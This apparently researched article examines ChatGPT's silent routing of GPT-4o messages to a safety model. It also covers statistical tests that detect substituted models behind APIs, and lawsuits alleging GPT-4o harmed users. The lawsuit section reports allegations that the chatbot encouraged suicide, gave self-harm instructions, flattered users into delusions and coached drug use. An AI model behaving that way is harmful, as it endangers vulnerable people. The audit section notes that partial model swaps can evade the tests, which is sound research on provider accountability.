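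Several of the rerouted messages showed no sign of distress. One was a contented remark, "Mmm.. It definitely is a welcome one, Nexus." Another asked how the language model's view differed from that of Nexus. Lex also found that "Distil that last reply for me" went to GPT-5 as usual, while a nearly identical request, "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me", went to the safety model.

Lex concluded from this that any prompt with emotional or persona-based content triggered a switch, and called the evidence irrefutable, but it is much weaker than that. Showing that every such prompt triggers the router requires a count of the emotional prompts in the log that did not, which Lex doesn't report. Lex doesn't even report how many of the 48 messages were rerouted. The matched prompts differ in both the praise and the name, and they presumably followed different earlier messages, which may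 also affect routing. Lex doesn't report repeating the comparison.

The explanations are also guesswork, because the technical data showed that a switch had happened and which model answered, but not why. Lex's account of how OpenAI's classifier weighed a word like "Mmm" is an interpretation, made partly by another AI model. Lex also described the safety model as more restrictive without comparing its answers with those of ordinary GPT-5. Every test used GPT-5, though the complaints Turley was answering were about GPT-4o.

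A smaller finding holds despite these objections. For at least one user, ChatGPT sent messages to a safety model when nothing in them suggested distress. A handful of clear cases is enough to show this, and The Decoder reported that other users had confirmed similar results. The finding is consistent with Turley's wording but not with the impression OpenAI had given on 2 September.

OpenAI did not confirm the rest. The model Turley described as "GPT-5 designed to handle these contexts with extra care" is probably gpt-5-chat-safety, but he did not use that name or mention gpt-5-a-t-mini. He did not publish a list of triggers, the number of messages rerouted or an error rate. One subscriber wrote in the forum thread *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?* that customer support had attributed the switches to a "safety routing" test for emotional or sensitive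 content. This matches Turley's account but adds no new information, and the subscriber still suspected a bug.

Lex guessed that OpenAI was concerned about attachment to a persona, and not only about crises, and a later change to the Model Spec makes this somewhat more plausible. On 27 October OpenAI added a section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, even when someone sees the assistant as a companion. Turley had said that routing was meant to produce answers in line with the Model Spec, and within a month the Spec explicitly covered the kind of relationship many GPT-4o users valued. This doesn't show that the September router checked for such relationships.

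### Why OpenAI might refuse an opt-out

The argument for routing without an opt-out is that an opt-out would remove the protection from many of the people OpenAI built it for. A person in a crisis is badly placed to decide which model should answer, and someone who has come to depend on GPT-4o's agreement is especially likely to switch a safeguard off. As heise noted, OpenAI was also facing a lawsuit over the recent suicide of a teenager whom ChatGPT had allegedly offered to help with a farewell note.

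OpenAI had some grounds for thinking the substitute was better. More than 90 doctors in 30 countries, including psychiatrists and pediatricians, had contributed to its research on how models should behave in mental health contexts. On 3 October, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant to recognize distress and calm conversations down. It judged the updated model as good as GPT-5 Thinking on these questions, and began sending sensitive messages to it because it replied faster. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which OpenAI published on 27 October, reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut the responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65% to 80%.

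OpenAI produced those figures using its own definition of a good response, and they cover ChatGPT's default model, which was no longer GPT-4o. If the update worked, a distressed person who had selected GPT-4o could benefit only if OpenAI sent their message to the updated model. Routing also let OpenAI keep offering GPT-4o without having it answer the messages that worried the company most. Otherwise OpenAI might have withdrawn the model, which its defenders would have liked even less.

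The system harms users when it misjudges their messages. It may switch a subscriber who writes fiction about grief, or who is simply affectionate with the chatbot, away from their selected model several times an hour. Lex contrasted this with a post of 16 September in which Altman promised to "treat our adult users like adults" and to allow flirtatious talk if they asked for it. Lex's examples do not show ChatGPT refusing any such request. Still, a company that makes this promise and also routes messages based on emotional content should tell users when the promise applies and when the routing does.

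The opt-out and the label are separate demands. A label would only tell the user which model had written the reply, leaving the safeguard fully in place.

### The case for a visible label

ChatGPT already had something close to a label. When GPT-4o returned in August, OpenAI let users see which model had produced an answer by hovering over the Regenerate button under it, as The Decoder noticed. Users gave conflicting accounts of what they saw after a switch. In the forum thread *Complaints about secretly switching models*, one person wrote that ChatGPT had moved to GPT-5 "while still displaying “GPT‑4o” in the UI". In *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, another asked why the words "GPT-5 used" had appeared. Both may be right, since the menu shows what the user selected and a note on the reply can show which model answered, but many people still had to discover the switch for themselves.

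The second of these users wanted OpenAI to publish the triggers, document when it might pass a GPT-4o message to another model, and let subscribers lock a conversation to GPT-4o. Of these three changes, only the lock would weaken the safeguard. In the same post, the user argued that hidden switching makes ChatGPT hard to audit, because developers, researchers and creators can't trace a change in behavior to its cause. Someone who judges GPT-4o by its replies in ChatGPT may be crediting or blaming it for replies that GPT-5 wrote.

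A label could have given only the model's name, not the reason for the switch, so it need not have embarrassed people by telling them the system had flagged them as being in trouble. It would also have given determined users little new help in rephrasing messages until GPT-4o answered, because ChatGPT already named the active model to anyone who asked. OpenAI raised neither objection to labels in its September statements. The lack of a label mainly affected users who didn't know to ask.

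Under its September plans for teenagers, OpenAI would notify parents who had linked their accounts when the system detected that their child was in acute distress, but it planned no equivalent message to adults whose own words had triggered the router. The Decoder reported complaints that the system felt patronizing and blurred the line between protecting children and restricting everyone.

### 11 December: the router rollback

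On 11 December 2025, OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning models for Free users and subscribers to Go, a cheaper plan. Their messages now went to GPT-5.2 Instant by default, and they had to select Thinking to use a reasoning model. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router. In release notes quoted by Gizmodo, OpenAI said the purpose was "to maximize choice".

Wired, which spotted the note, reported other reasons, summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. A source familiar with the matter told Wired that the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. OpenAI told Wired that Free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience, and that it might bring the router back for them once the technology improved.

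The claim about daily users comes from one unnamed person and includes no figure. It is plausible, and it fits with OpenAI's decision to add an "Answer now" button that cuts a model's thinking short. The figures for reasoning use are better sourced but older. Altman published the rise from under 1% to 7% of free users within days of the August launch, so it does not show how many people were using reasoning models by December.

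The rise in reasoning also increased costs, since reasoning takes more computing power. The Decoder suggested cost as a further motive for dropping the router, and Gizmodo thought OpenAI was betting that people wouldn't notice. OpenAI did not give cost as a reason. But the router's design led to both slower answers and higher costs, so dropping it addressed both. In August, Altman had presented the growth in reasoning as a benefit to users, and four months later OpenAI stopped providing reasoning automatically to most of them.

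According to The Decoder, the rollback also ended the forwarding of messages in which Free and Go users showed distress. OpenAI's stated reason was that GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety benchmarks. The change was limited because the router had been sending such messages from GPT-5 Auto to GPT-5 Instant since 3 October, and these users now had a newer Instant model for everything. Safety routing still mattered for the paying subscribers who could select an older model.

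### How ChatGPT chooses and labels models in late 2026

OpenAI scaled back automatic model choice during 2026. In March it reduced the main menu to Instant, Thinking and Pro, and moved the Auto function into a settings panel, as The Decoder reported. In June it replaced most of these names with levels of effort: Instant, Medium, High and, for Pro subscribers, Extra High and two Pro settings. In August an updated GPT-5.6 Sol began handling both quick and longer replies for Plus and Pro, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026), so changing levels no longer necessarily meant changing models.

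On 14 September 2026 OpenAI retired automatic switching from Instant to Thinking for Plus and Pro subscribers worldwide. According to an OpenAI help page, typing "think harder", which Mollick had recommended a year earlier, no longer moves them to a higher level. Free and Go users have a Think button. Individual customers no longer have the automatic choice between quick answers and reasoning that OpenAI launched with GPT-5, although some workplace accounts may still have a version of it.

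The new labels show how much effort users are requesting, but not which model will respond. On 7 October 2026 OpenAI began using GPT-6 Sol for paying users' chat settings, from Instant through Extra High, and it was due to start giving Free and Go users GPT-6 Luna the next day. "Medium" therefore works much like an alias. The amount of effort behind a setting can also change. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the thinking time for two settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking and accidentally shortened it for a third, Extended. It restored Extended on 4 February and described these changes in a release note that day, more than three weeks after the first reduction.

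In a September 2026 entry, OpenAI ended automatic reasoning, the router's original purpose, but said that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes". It did not explain there what triggers a switch, which model takes over or whether the user sees a label. OpenAI gave more detail that month about safety interventions for GPT-6 Astra, a model that can carry out long tasks on its own. If safety monitoring suggests that Astra has misinterpreted its instructions, ChatGPT may pause or stop the conversation so that the user can review what happened and decide how to proceed.

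## How a user or researcher can tell which model answered

A subscriber who suspects that GPT-5 wrote a reply in a GPT-4o conversation can ask the chatbot, check the information OpenAI displays or sends with the reply, or compare many replies statistically. Asking is the easiest method but the least reliable.

### Asking the model

Turley did not say where ChatGPT would get the active model's name when a user asked for it. A language model cannot look up its name in its own weights, and it can give the name only if it learned it in training or the system prompt contains it. Otherwise, according to *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), the model falls back on patterns from its early training text, which mentions many other models. That text mostly predates the model, so an older model's name is a likely guess.

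Li and colleagues tested 27 models, and seven misidentified themselves. The researchers also cite reports that GPT-4 identified itself as GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 when called through the API. The output of the models that misidentified themselves was quite different from that of the models they named, so the researchers attributed the errors to hallucination rather than copying.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that four later reasoning models named their model family correctly in 314 of 320 trials but never gave their exact model name. GPT-4o, by contrast, seemed to lack any clear recognition of its identity. Knowing the family doesn't help a ChatGPT user tell GPT-4o from GPT-5, because both are GPT models from OpenAI.

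A provider can also change how a model identifies itself. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked several open models who they were, 500 times each, and the models named only their family and developer. The models answered direct questions about their size or numerical precision correctly less than 5% of the time. The researchers then added a line to the system prompt telling three of the models that they were Meta's LLaMA, and those models gave correct answers much less often.

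If OpenAI writes the active model's name into the system prompt, ChatGPT will usually repeat it when asked which model it is, and the answer is then about as trustworthy as a label from OpenAI. If OpenAI doesn't, the answer is partly a guess. The user can't tell whether the system prompt included the name.

Pasting an earlier reply into ChatGPT and asking which model wrote it is also unreliable. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models asked which of ten models wrote a text scored close to chance, and many rarely named themselves. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that other researchers have found that models have some ability to recognize their own text. The general question is still open, but even the positive findings wouldn't justify trusting ChatGPT's answer about a particular reply.

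### Labels and metadata

Because of safety routing, a model picker that shows "GPT-4o" does not prove that GPT-4o wrote a particular reply. The note that appears when a user hovers over Regenerate is better evidence because it applies only to that reply.

The hidden technical data that revealed gpt-5-chat-safety is strong evidence when it contradicts what OpenAI has said publicly, because OpenAI had no obvious reason to send the name of an undocumented model it wasn't using. If no such name appears, that is weaker evidence that no undocumented model answered, because OpenAI can stop sending the names at any time.

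Developers get a fuller record in the data that the API returns with each reply, which OpenAI's *Chat streaming* reference page describes. One field names the model, and `system_fingerprint` identifies the configuration of the system that ran it. A third gives the reason the reply ended, including whether a content filter removed part of it. A developer who saves these fields can find the day something changed, though not necessarily what changed.

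All of this information comes from the provider, and it can mislead even when the provider is honest. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that infrastructure faults at Anthropic degraded Claude's replies in 2025 and went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A label reading "Claude Sonnet 4" would presumably have been correct throughout, but it would not have revealed the problem.

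Response times and token counts give indirect clues. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5. In 35% of the comparisons, the reseller's response times varied more than twice as much as the official service's. Switching between models could cause that, but so could an overloaded server.

### A two-sample test, step by step

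A statistical test can check whether a service is running a particular model without relying on anyone's account of which model ran. A model's replies to the same prompt vary, but each model has its own pattern of variation. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a copy of the model they know is genuine, then checks whether the two sets of replies differ more than two sets from a single model would.

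Suppose the only prompt is "Describe the sea in three words", and the tester collects four replies from each side. The replies and numbers in this example are invented.

| Reference (invented) | Service (invented) |
|---|---|
| vast, blue, restless | calm, blue, endless |
| vast, blue, endless | calm, deep, endless |
| vast, deep, restless | calm, blue, endless |
| vast, blue, restless | vast, blue, endless |

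The distance between two replies is the number of positions where their words differ. The two replies in the top row differ in the first and third positions, so their distance is 2. The average distance is 1.875 across all 16 pairs of one reference reply and one service reply, and 1 across pairs from the same column, a gap of 0.875.

With so few replies, a gap could arise by chance. To see how often, the tester measures the gap for every way of dividing the eight replies into two groups of four. Two of the 35 possible divisions, including the original, give a gap of at least 0.875. If one model had written all the replies, the probability of a gap this large would therefore be 2/35, or 5.7%.

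Testers usually require a probability below 5% before they call a difference real, so this one could still be luck, even though the service's frequent use of "calm" looks suspicious. More prompts would help. If a second prompt produced the same pattern, and the tester shuffled each prompt's replies separately, the probability would fall to 2/35 × 2/35, or about 0.3%.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) introduced this kind of test for language-model services in *Model Equality Testing*. They measured distance with the Maximum Mean Discrepancy. For a single prompt, their preferred version is twice the gap in the example, with tokens or characters in place of words. They used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a fragment of Wikipedia, and collected an average of ten replies per prompt.

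The researchers first tried the test on models they had altered themselves, with the false-alarm rate set at 5%. It caught a median of 77.4% of changes such as quantization, which means storing a model's weights less precisely to save memory. Swaps between models were easier to detect. The test caught all of them except those within Meta's Llama family, where it caught about 75%. Some generations of OpenAI's models wrote quite differently from each other, so a swap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 might well be detectable if the tester had a genuine reference.

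Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints (addresses at which a company offers a model) from nine companies that served Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave replies that differed from those of the weights Meta had published, and each audit cost less than a dollar. A failed test does not prove a swap, since quantization or a badly implemented setting can also make an endpoint fail. Liang co-founded one of the nine companies, Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses his role and says that no audited company saw the results before publication.

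### How well the tests work

A provider that swaps the model for only some replies is much harder to catch. Cai and colleagues mixed replies from an original Llama model with replies from a quantized version. When 20% of the replies came from the quantized version, the test flagged the mix about 5% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate. But quantization is a subtle change, and a different model would be easier to detect.

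*SLICE* (2026) uses prompts chosen to make that trace as clear as possible. The prompts ask for random output, because language models are bad at randomness in different ways. In 28,000 replies per model and prompt, the researchers found that the two models' answers barely overlapped, so even one reply was strong evidence of which model had written it. The replies were real, but the researchers simulated the routing by mixing them at random.

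Tests can also wrongly flag a provider's legitimate settings as a model swap. Providers set the temperature, which controls how much a model's replies vary, and write default system prompts, usually without documenting either. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that a tester who compares the service with a single reference setup may mistake these settings for a different model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measured the problem using 80 queries per test. Its method flagged 78% of swaps to another model and only 8% of small temperature changes, but it also flagged 61% of cases in which only the reasoning effort had changed. That would be a serious weakness when testing ChatGPT, where OpenAI adjusts thinking times without changing the models' names.

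Other researchers try to identify the model, not just detect a difference. *Forty Questions* (2026) used forty one-word answers to pick the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of cases, and found that 92 of 96 commercial endpoints matched the model they advertised. Resellers did worse in a check by Zhang and colleagues, where 11 of 24 endpoints at three shadow APIs failed. One endpoint advertised as GPT-4o-mini most resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

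Zhang and colleagues also measured the error rates of both kinds of test on six endpoints whose models they knew. Their identification method wrongly flagged 3% of endpoints that served the advertised model and missed 5% of substitutions. Gao and colleagues' test wrongly flagged 4.67% and missed 18.67%.

Passing such a test does not guarantee normal behavior. All three resellers' versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity check, but they answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 83.82% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning cut back.

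Chauvin and colleagues compare an endpoint with its own past outputs rather than with an outside reference. They look for prompts on which two possible first words are almost exactly tied, so that even a tiny change to the model shifts which one it produces. They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days, sending five prompts three times each, and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to another. The method requires setting the temperature as low as the endpoint allows and seeing the first word the model produces.

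An earlier method from the same group uses log probabilities, which measure how likely the model was to produce each token. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), they can reveal a single step of further training. But only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a widely used gateway, returned log probabilities.

### Why ChatGPT is a hard case

Most of these methods were built for APIs, and ChatGPT lacks nearly everything they need. *API-TAIL*'s method requires a genuine copy of the model on the tester's own computer, which rules it out for GPT-4o because OpenAI has not published the model's weights. The same requirement rules out the test that Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) designed to be hard for a dishonest provider to recognize, in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification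 for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that users of chat products see only a fixed interface and cannot control settings such as temperature or see internal logs.

The API version of GPT-4o is a poor reference for checking which model answered in ChatGPT. The API's last dated GPT-4o snapshot is older than the version ChatGPT used in 2025, and ChatGPT adds its own instructions. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared GPT-4o in ChatGPT and the API and found that it referred people to help 40 times as often in ChatGPT. A two-sample test would therefore show a large difference between the two even if OpenAI had never rerouted a message.

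*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) had the same difficulty with seven chat systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The researchers could match each one only approximately to an API model, because the companies generally don't reveal which version wrote a given reply. They created new accounts for the study, which at least kept memories of earlier conversations from affecting the results.

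ChatGPT's earlier answers are also an unreliable baseline, because its behavior can change while the model's name stays the same. On 22 January 2026, OpenAI announced a system prompt change to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. On 10 February, it announced an update to the model's style and quality, and kept the name. A sensitive test should detect both changes, but it could not distinguish either from a switch to another model.

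*SLICE* and *API-TAIL* both assume that a provider substitutes replies at random, but OpenAI's safety routing selects messages by their content. A request for a random number is not emotional, so GPT-4o would normally answer it. A test made up of such requests would therefore correctly identify GPT-4o, even if GPT-5 were answering the same user's messages about a death in the family. To measure safety routing, researchers would need emotional test messages and GPT-4o's genuine replies to them, which only OpenAI can be sure of producing.

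A two-sample test compares whole sets of replies, but most users want to know about one. Software trained to recognize models by their style can judge single texts. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which such software was right about 98% of the time for unrelated models and 80% for larger and smaller models in the same series. When switches are rare, many of its flags would be wrong even at 98% accuracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-5 wrote 50 of a user's 1,000 replies and GPT-4o wrote the other 950. The software would correctly flag 49 of GPT-5's replies and wrongly flag 19 of GPT-4o's, so more than a quarter of its flags would be false. At 80% accuracy, more than four in five would be. OpenAI's label is better evidence about a single reply, provided that OpenAI shows it and the company's records are right.

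Cai and colleagues see more promise in hardware. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that can certify which code and weights it ran. When they served a small Llama model this way, total speed fell by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests. OpenAI could in principle publish a short digital fingerprint of each model for users to check against the certificate, without releasing the weights. Users would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of OpenAI's account of its routing, but OpenAI would still have to install the system.

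## Whether GPT-4o was safe to keep

On 26 August 2025, two weeks after OpenAI restored GPT-4o for subscribers, Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company and Altman over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had died by suicide in April. Other families sued later, and many of them blamed GPT-4o in particular. If the families are right, OpenAI should not have brought the model back.

### The lawsuits

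The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) relies mainly on product liability, the law on injuries from defective goods. Under strict liability, Adam's parents have to prove that ChatGPT's design was defective, or that OpenAI failed to warn of a danger, and that this caused his death. They do not have to prove that OpenAI was careless. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of negligence, which does require carelessness, and of unfair business practices.

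Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and soon told it about suicidal thoughts. His parents allege that the chatbot encouraged him and gave him instructions. They also allege that OpenAI blocked users who asked for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm in the same way (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025).

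OpenAI answered on 25 November, calling the death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It said he had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began years before he first used it. OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" of the product, since its terms forbid asking for advice about suicide. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act."

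The chat logs are sealed, so outsiders cannot check either account. Both could be partly true, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still encourage someone in other messages.

On 6 November 2025, lawyers filed seven more suits in California. Four concern people who died: Zane Shamblin (23), Amaurie Lacey (17), Joshua Enneking, and Joe Ceccanti (48). Those four suits accuse OpenAI of aiding or encouraging suicide, which is a crime in the state. The plaintiffs in the other three, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, say ChatGPT drove them into delusions.

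The plaintiffs' lawyers asked for one judge to handle these seven suits and *Raine*, which led to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). In their request, they said the cases all involve features that made users dependent: a memory full of intimate details, human-like mannerisms, flattery that mirrored users' emotions, a habit of prolonging conversations, and availability at all hours. GPT-4o's defenders valued several of the same features, so the two sides mostly agree about what the model was like but disagree about how it affected people.

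The lawyers also wrote that all eight cases concern GPT-4o, harm from April 2025 onward, and "the same version of that product". The last claim is doubtful. ChatGPT ran two versions of GPT-4o in April 2025 alone, because OpenAI released a sycophantic update and then rolled it back. A plaintiff harmed in the last week of April may have been using a different version from one harmed in June. OpenAI never released either version as a dated snapshot, so an expert who wanted to test one would have to get it from OpenAI.

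Some plaintiffs trace the harm to the arrival of GPT-4o. In the Shamblin case, the parents allege that ChatGPT caused their son's mental illness and death after its upgrade to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). Plaintiffs in several suits also allege that OpenAI rushed the launch. They allege that Altman learned Google would present its Gemini model on 14 May 2024, moved GPT-4o's release to the day before, and so cut months of planned safety testing to one week, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*.

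That article is about a lawsuit Kristie Carrier filed in June 2026 over the death of her daughter Alice, 24, in July 2025. She alleges that Alice told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts about 41 times, starting in January 2024, and that OpenAI never intervened. GPT-4o was released in May 2024, so an earlier model may have answered some of those messages.

Other suits involve different kinds of harm. In May 2026 the parents of Samuel Nelson, a 19-year-old student, alleged that GPT-4o had acted as a "drug coach" before his fatal overdose (Daily Journal, *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use*, 2026). The estate of Suzanne Adams, 83, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2025, alleging that ChatGPT intensified the paranoid delusions of her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed her and then himself (Fortune, 2025).

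### Where the cases stand

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy brought 12 cases together for joint handling in San Francisco and paused them until a trial judge took over. OpenAI had supported the request, while the Raines and the bank representing Adams's estate had opposed it.

Soelberg's own estate had sued in federal court, and OpenAI asked the judge there to dismiss or pause that case because of the state case. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, he reasoned that whether the model encouraged harm to others was a different question from whether it encouraged self-harm. Neither judge decided whether GPT-4o was defective or had caused a death.

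By July, OpenAI faced about two dozen such suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. In October, eight state attorneys general sued on the same day. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. The states cite the sycophancy of some models, but their complaints cover much more than GPT-4o, including data collection from children. With Florida, which sued in June, nine states now have cases in their own courts. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described families who were still finding out whether they could hold the company legally responsible.

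One of those families is that of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His parents allege that on 30 March he asked ChatGPT about ending his life and that nobody alerted them, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). GPT-4o had been gone from ChatGPT for more than six weeks by then, so a newer model almost certainly answered. If the allegation is accurate, retiring GPT-4o did not solve the problem.

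Even if every allegation is true, the lawsuits cannot establish that GPT-4o was more dangerous than other models. It was ChatGPT's default for more than a year, so most people who came to harm while using ChatGPT in that period were probably using it. Among hundreds of millions of users, some would have died by suicide whichever model answered them. This does not excuse OpenAI in any individual case, where the chat logs may record what the model wrote. A fair comparison of models requires giving them the same messages and judging the replies by the same standard.

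### OpenAI's tests of October 2025

OpenAI had conceded some criticisms of GPT-4o before anyone sued. It wrote that the model sometimes missed signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and its launch tests found GPT-5 less sycophantic. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it wanted to improve, including how ChatGPT blocked content and connected people with emergency services.

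The main evidence came with the GPT-5 update of 3 October. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 27 October, repeats OpenAI's claim that the update cut undesired responses by 65% to 80%, without explaining how the company calculated that range. It refers readers to a companion post and reports a separate set of tests.

In these tests, OpenAI gave the same difficult conversations to the 15 August and 3 October versions of GPT-5 Instant. Another language model then judged whether each reply broke OpenAI's policies, and the score is the share of replies that did not. Two of the test sets were new, one covering unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT and the other covering conversations in which a user showed signs of delusions, psychosis or mania.

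| Test set | Acceptable replies, August version | Acceptable replies, October version | Fall in unacceptable replies (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusions, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% | 90% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% | 95% |
| Self-harm, intent | 87.4% | 93.3% | 47% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% | 44% |

In the first set, the number of replies that broke the rules fell from 727 to 74 per 1,000. OpenAI built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly, and it warned that the error rates did not represent normal traffic. Such a test will give the
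older model a low score and leave its successor plenty of room to improve, so the result does not mean that ChatGPT had been mishandling 73% of such conversations in ordinary use.

OpenAI also wrote the policies, chose the conversations, trained the model and ran the grader. Mental health experts helped it improve the model's replies, but the addendum does not report that any of them graded these tests. A grader that applies the developer's idea of a good reply may reward the model for learning the expected phrases. The improvement is large enough that some of it is probably real, though only people outside OpenAI could establish how much.

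The addendum's tables do not include GPT-4o, but they are still relevant to the August decision because the weaker model in the comparison is the GPT-5 that had just replaced it. By OpenAI's later standard, the warmer 15 August version of GPT-5 gave acceptable replies in only about half of the conversations about emotional reliance. The 7 August version has no score, so these figures do not show whether the added warmth made the replies worse.

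OpenAI therefore had a weaker safety case for moving distressed users to GPT-5 in August than in October. In August it could point to less flattery and fewer factual errors. After 3 October it could also point to a large improvement in how GPT-5 handled the conversations that most worried its critics.

### A test of empathy and safety

Outside OpenAI, *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested the complaint that newer models had lost their empathy. It compared GPT-4o with two later models, the reasoning model o4-mini and GPT-5-mini (a small version of GPT-5), running all three through the API.

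A clinical psychologist designed 14 scenarios, eight about mental health and six about companionship. In one, a lonely retiree comes to depend on the chatbot, and in another, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm is in acute distress. Each scenario has ten scripted user messages. The user discloses the problem in the first three and asks for advice or pushes against limits in the next two. The next two test the user's attachment to the chatbot, and the last three bring a new worry and a resolution.

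All three models received the same short instruction to be warm, helpful and honest about their limitations. The researchers ran every scenario five times per model, which produced 210 conversations and 2,100 replies. A service called EmpathyC then used a language model to score each reply from 1 to 10 on six measures, taking the earlier messages into account.

| Measure | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
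|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognizing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Safety of advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |
| Keeping suitable boundaries | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 |
| Weighted overall score | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 |

About 11.5% of the time, chance alone would produce differences in empathy at least as large as those in the study. For crises and advice, the figure was about 0.1% or less, so those results were much clearer. GPT-4o missed signs of danger more often than GPT-5-mini but was more careful about giving advice. The overall scores did not differ reliably, so the study does not show that either model was safer in every respect.

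Averages over ten messages hide the lowest scores. In the 17-year-old's conversation, GPT-4o averaged 3.6 for recognizing a crisis at the second and third messages, and failed to recognize it in two of five runs. GPT-5-mini's average never fell below 7.8. In the retiree's conversation, GPT-4o's score fell from 10 at the first message to 4 at the eighth, while GPT-5-mini's was 9.87.

GPT-4o did better in other scenarios. It scored 9.68 for the safety of its advice to a person with panic attacks, compared with 7.64 for GPT-5-mini. When a user tried to manipulate the models with guilt, GPT-4o kept perfect scores for boundaries through six messages, while the other two models' scores fell. Still, failing to notice that a teenager is in danger is usually a worse error than offering too much advice about panic attacks. The researchers' weighting reflects this, giving crises 30% of the overall score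 and advice 20%.

Keeman and Keeman suggest that users found GPT-4o more empathetic because its replies varied more, and users remembered the occasional deeply perceptive answer but forgot the mediocre ones. The data give this little support. GPT-4o's empathy scores varied only slightly more than GPT-5-mini's, and o4-mini's varied most of all, yet o4-mini did not gain a similar following. They respond that few ordinary users talked to o4-mini, but they did not test their explanation on users.

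The finding on empathy is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. All three models scored close to 9 out of 10, which left little room for a difference, and failing to find one does not prove the models were equal. No clinician checked the automated scores. The paper acknowledges that automated judges can favor apologetic or safe-sounding phrases, and it discloses that Michael Keeman founded the company that runs EmpathyC. The most alarming results, from individual scenarios, rest on five conversations per model.

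Keeman and Keeman also tested somewhat different models from the ones ChatGPT users had compared. They used GPT-5-mini, a small reasoning model, through the API, while GPT-5 Instant answered most messages in ChatGPT. The API's GPT-4o was older than ChatGPT's, and *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found that it was much less likely to refer people to help, so Keeman and Keeman may have overstated how often GPT-4o missed a crisis in ChatGPT. Their study is moderate evidence that GPT-4o was worse at noticing danger, but weak evidence about how much worse it was for the people who used it.

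### Whether people were helped, and whether removal hurt them

Many users would answer that none of these tests measured how much GPT-4o helped them. There is no reason to doubt their sincerity, but they cannot know how they would have done with another model or none. People whom GPT-4o harmed are also less likely to join a campaign to keep it.

Studies of other chatbots make it plausible that GPT-4o helped users. Keeman and Keeman cite a clinical trial in which Woebot, a mental health chatbot, significantly reduced symptoms of depression in young adults. But Woebot's developers built it for that purpose, while GPT-4o was a general assistant that had at times flattered its users. The trial shows that conversation with software can help some people, but it does not show that GPT-4o did.

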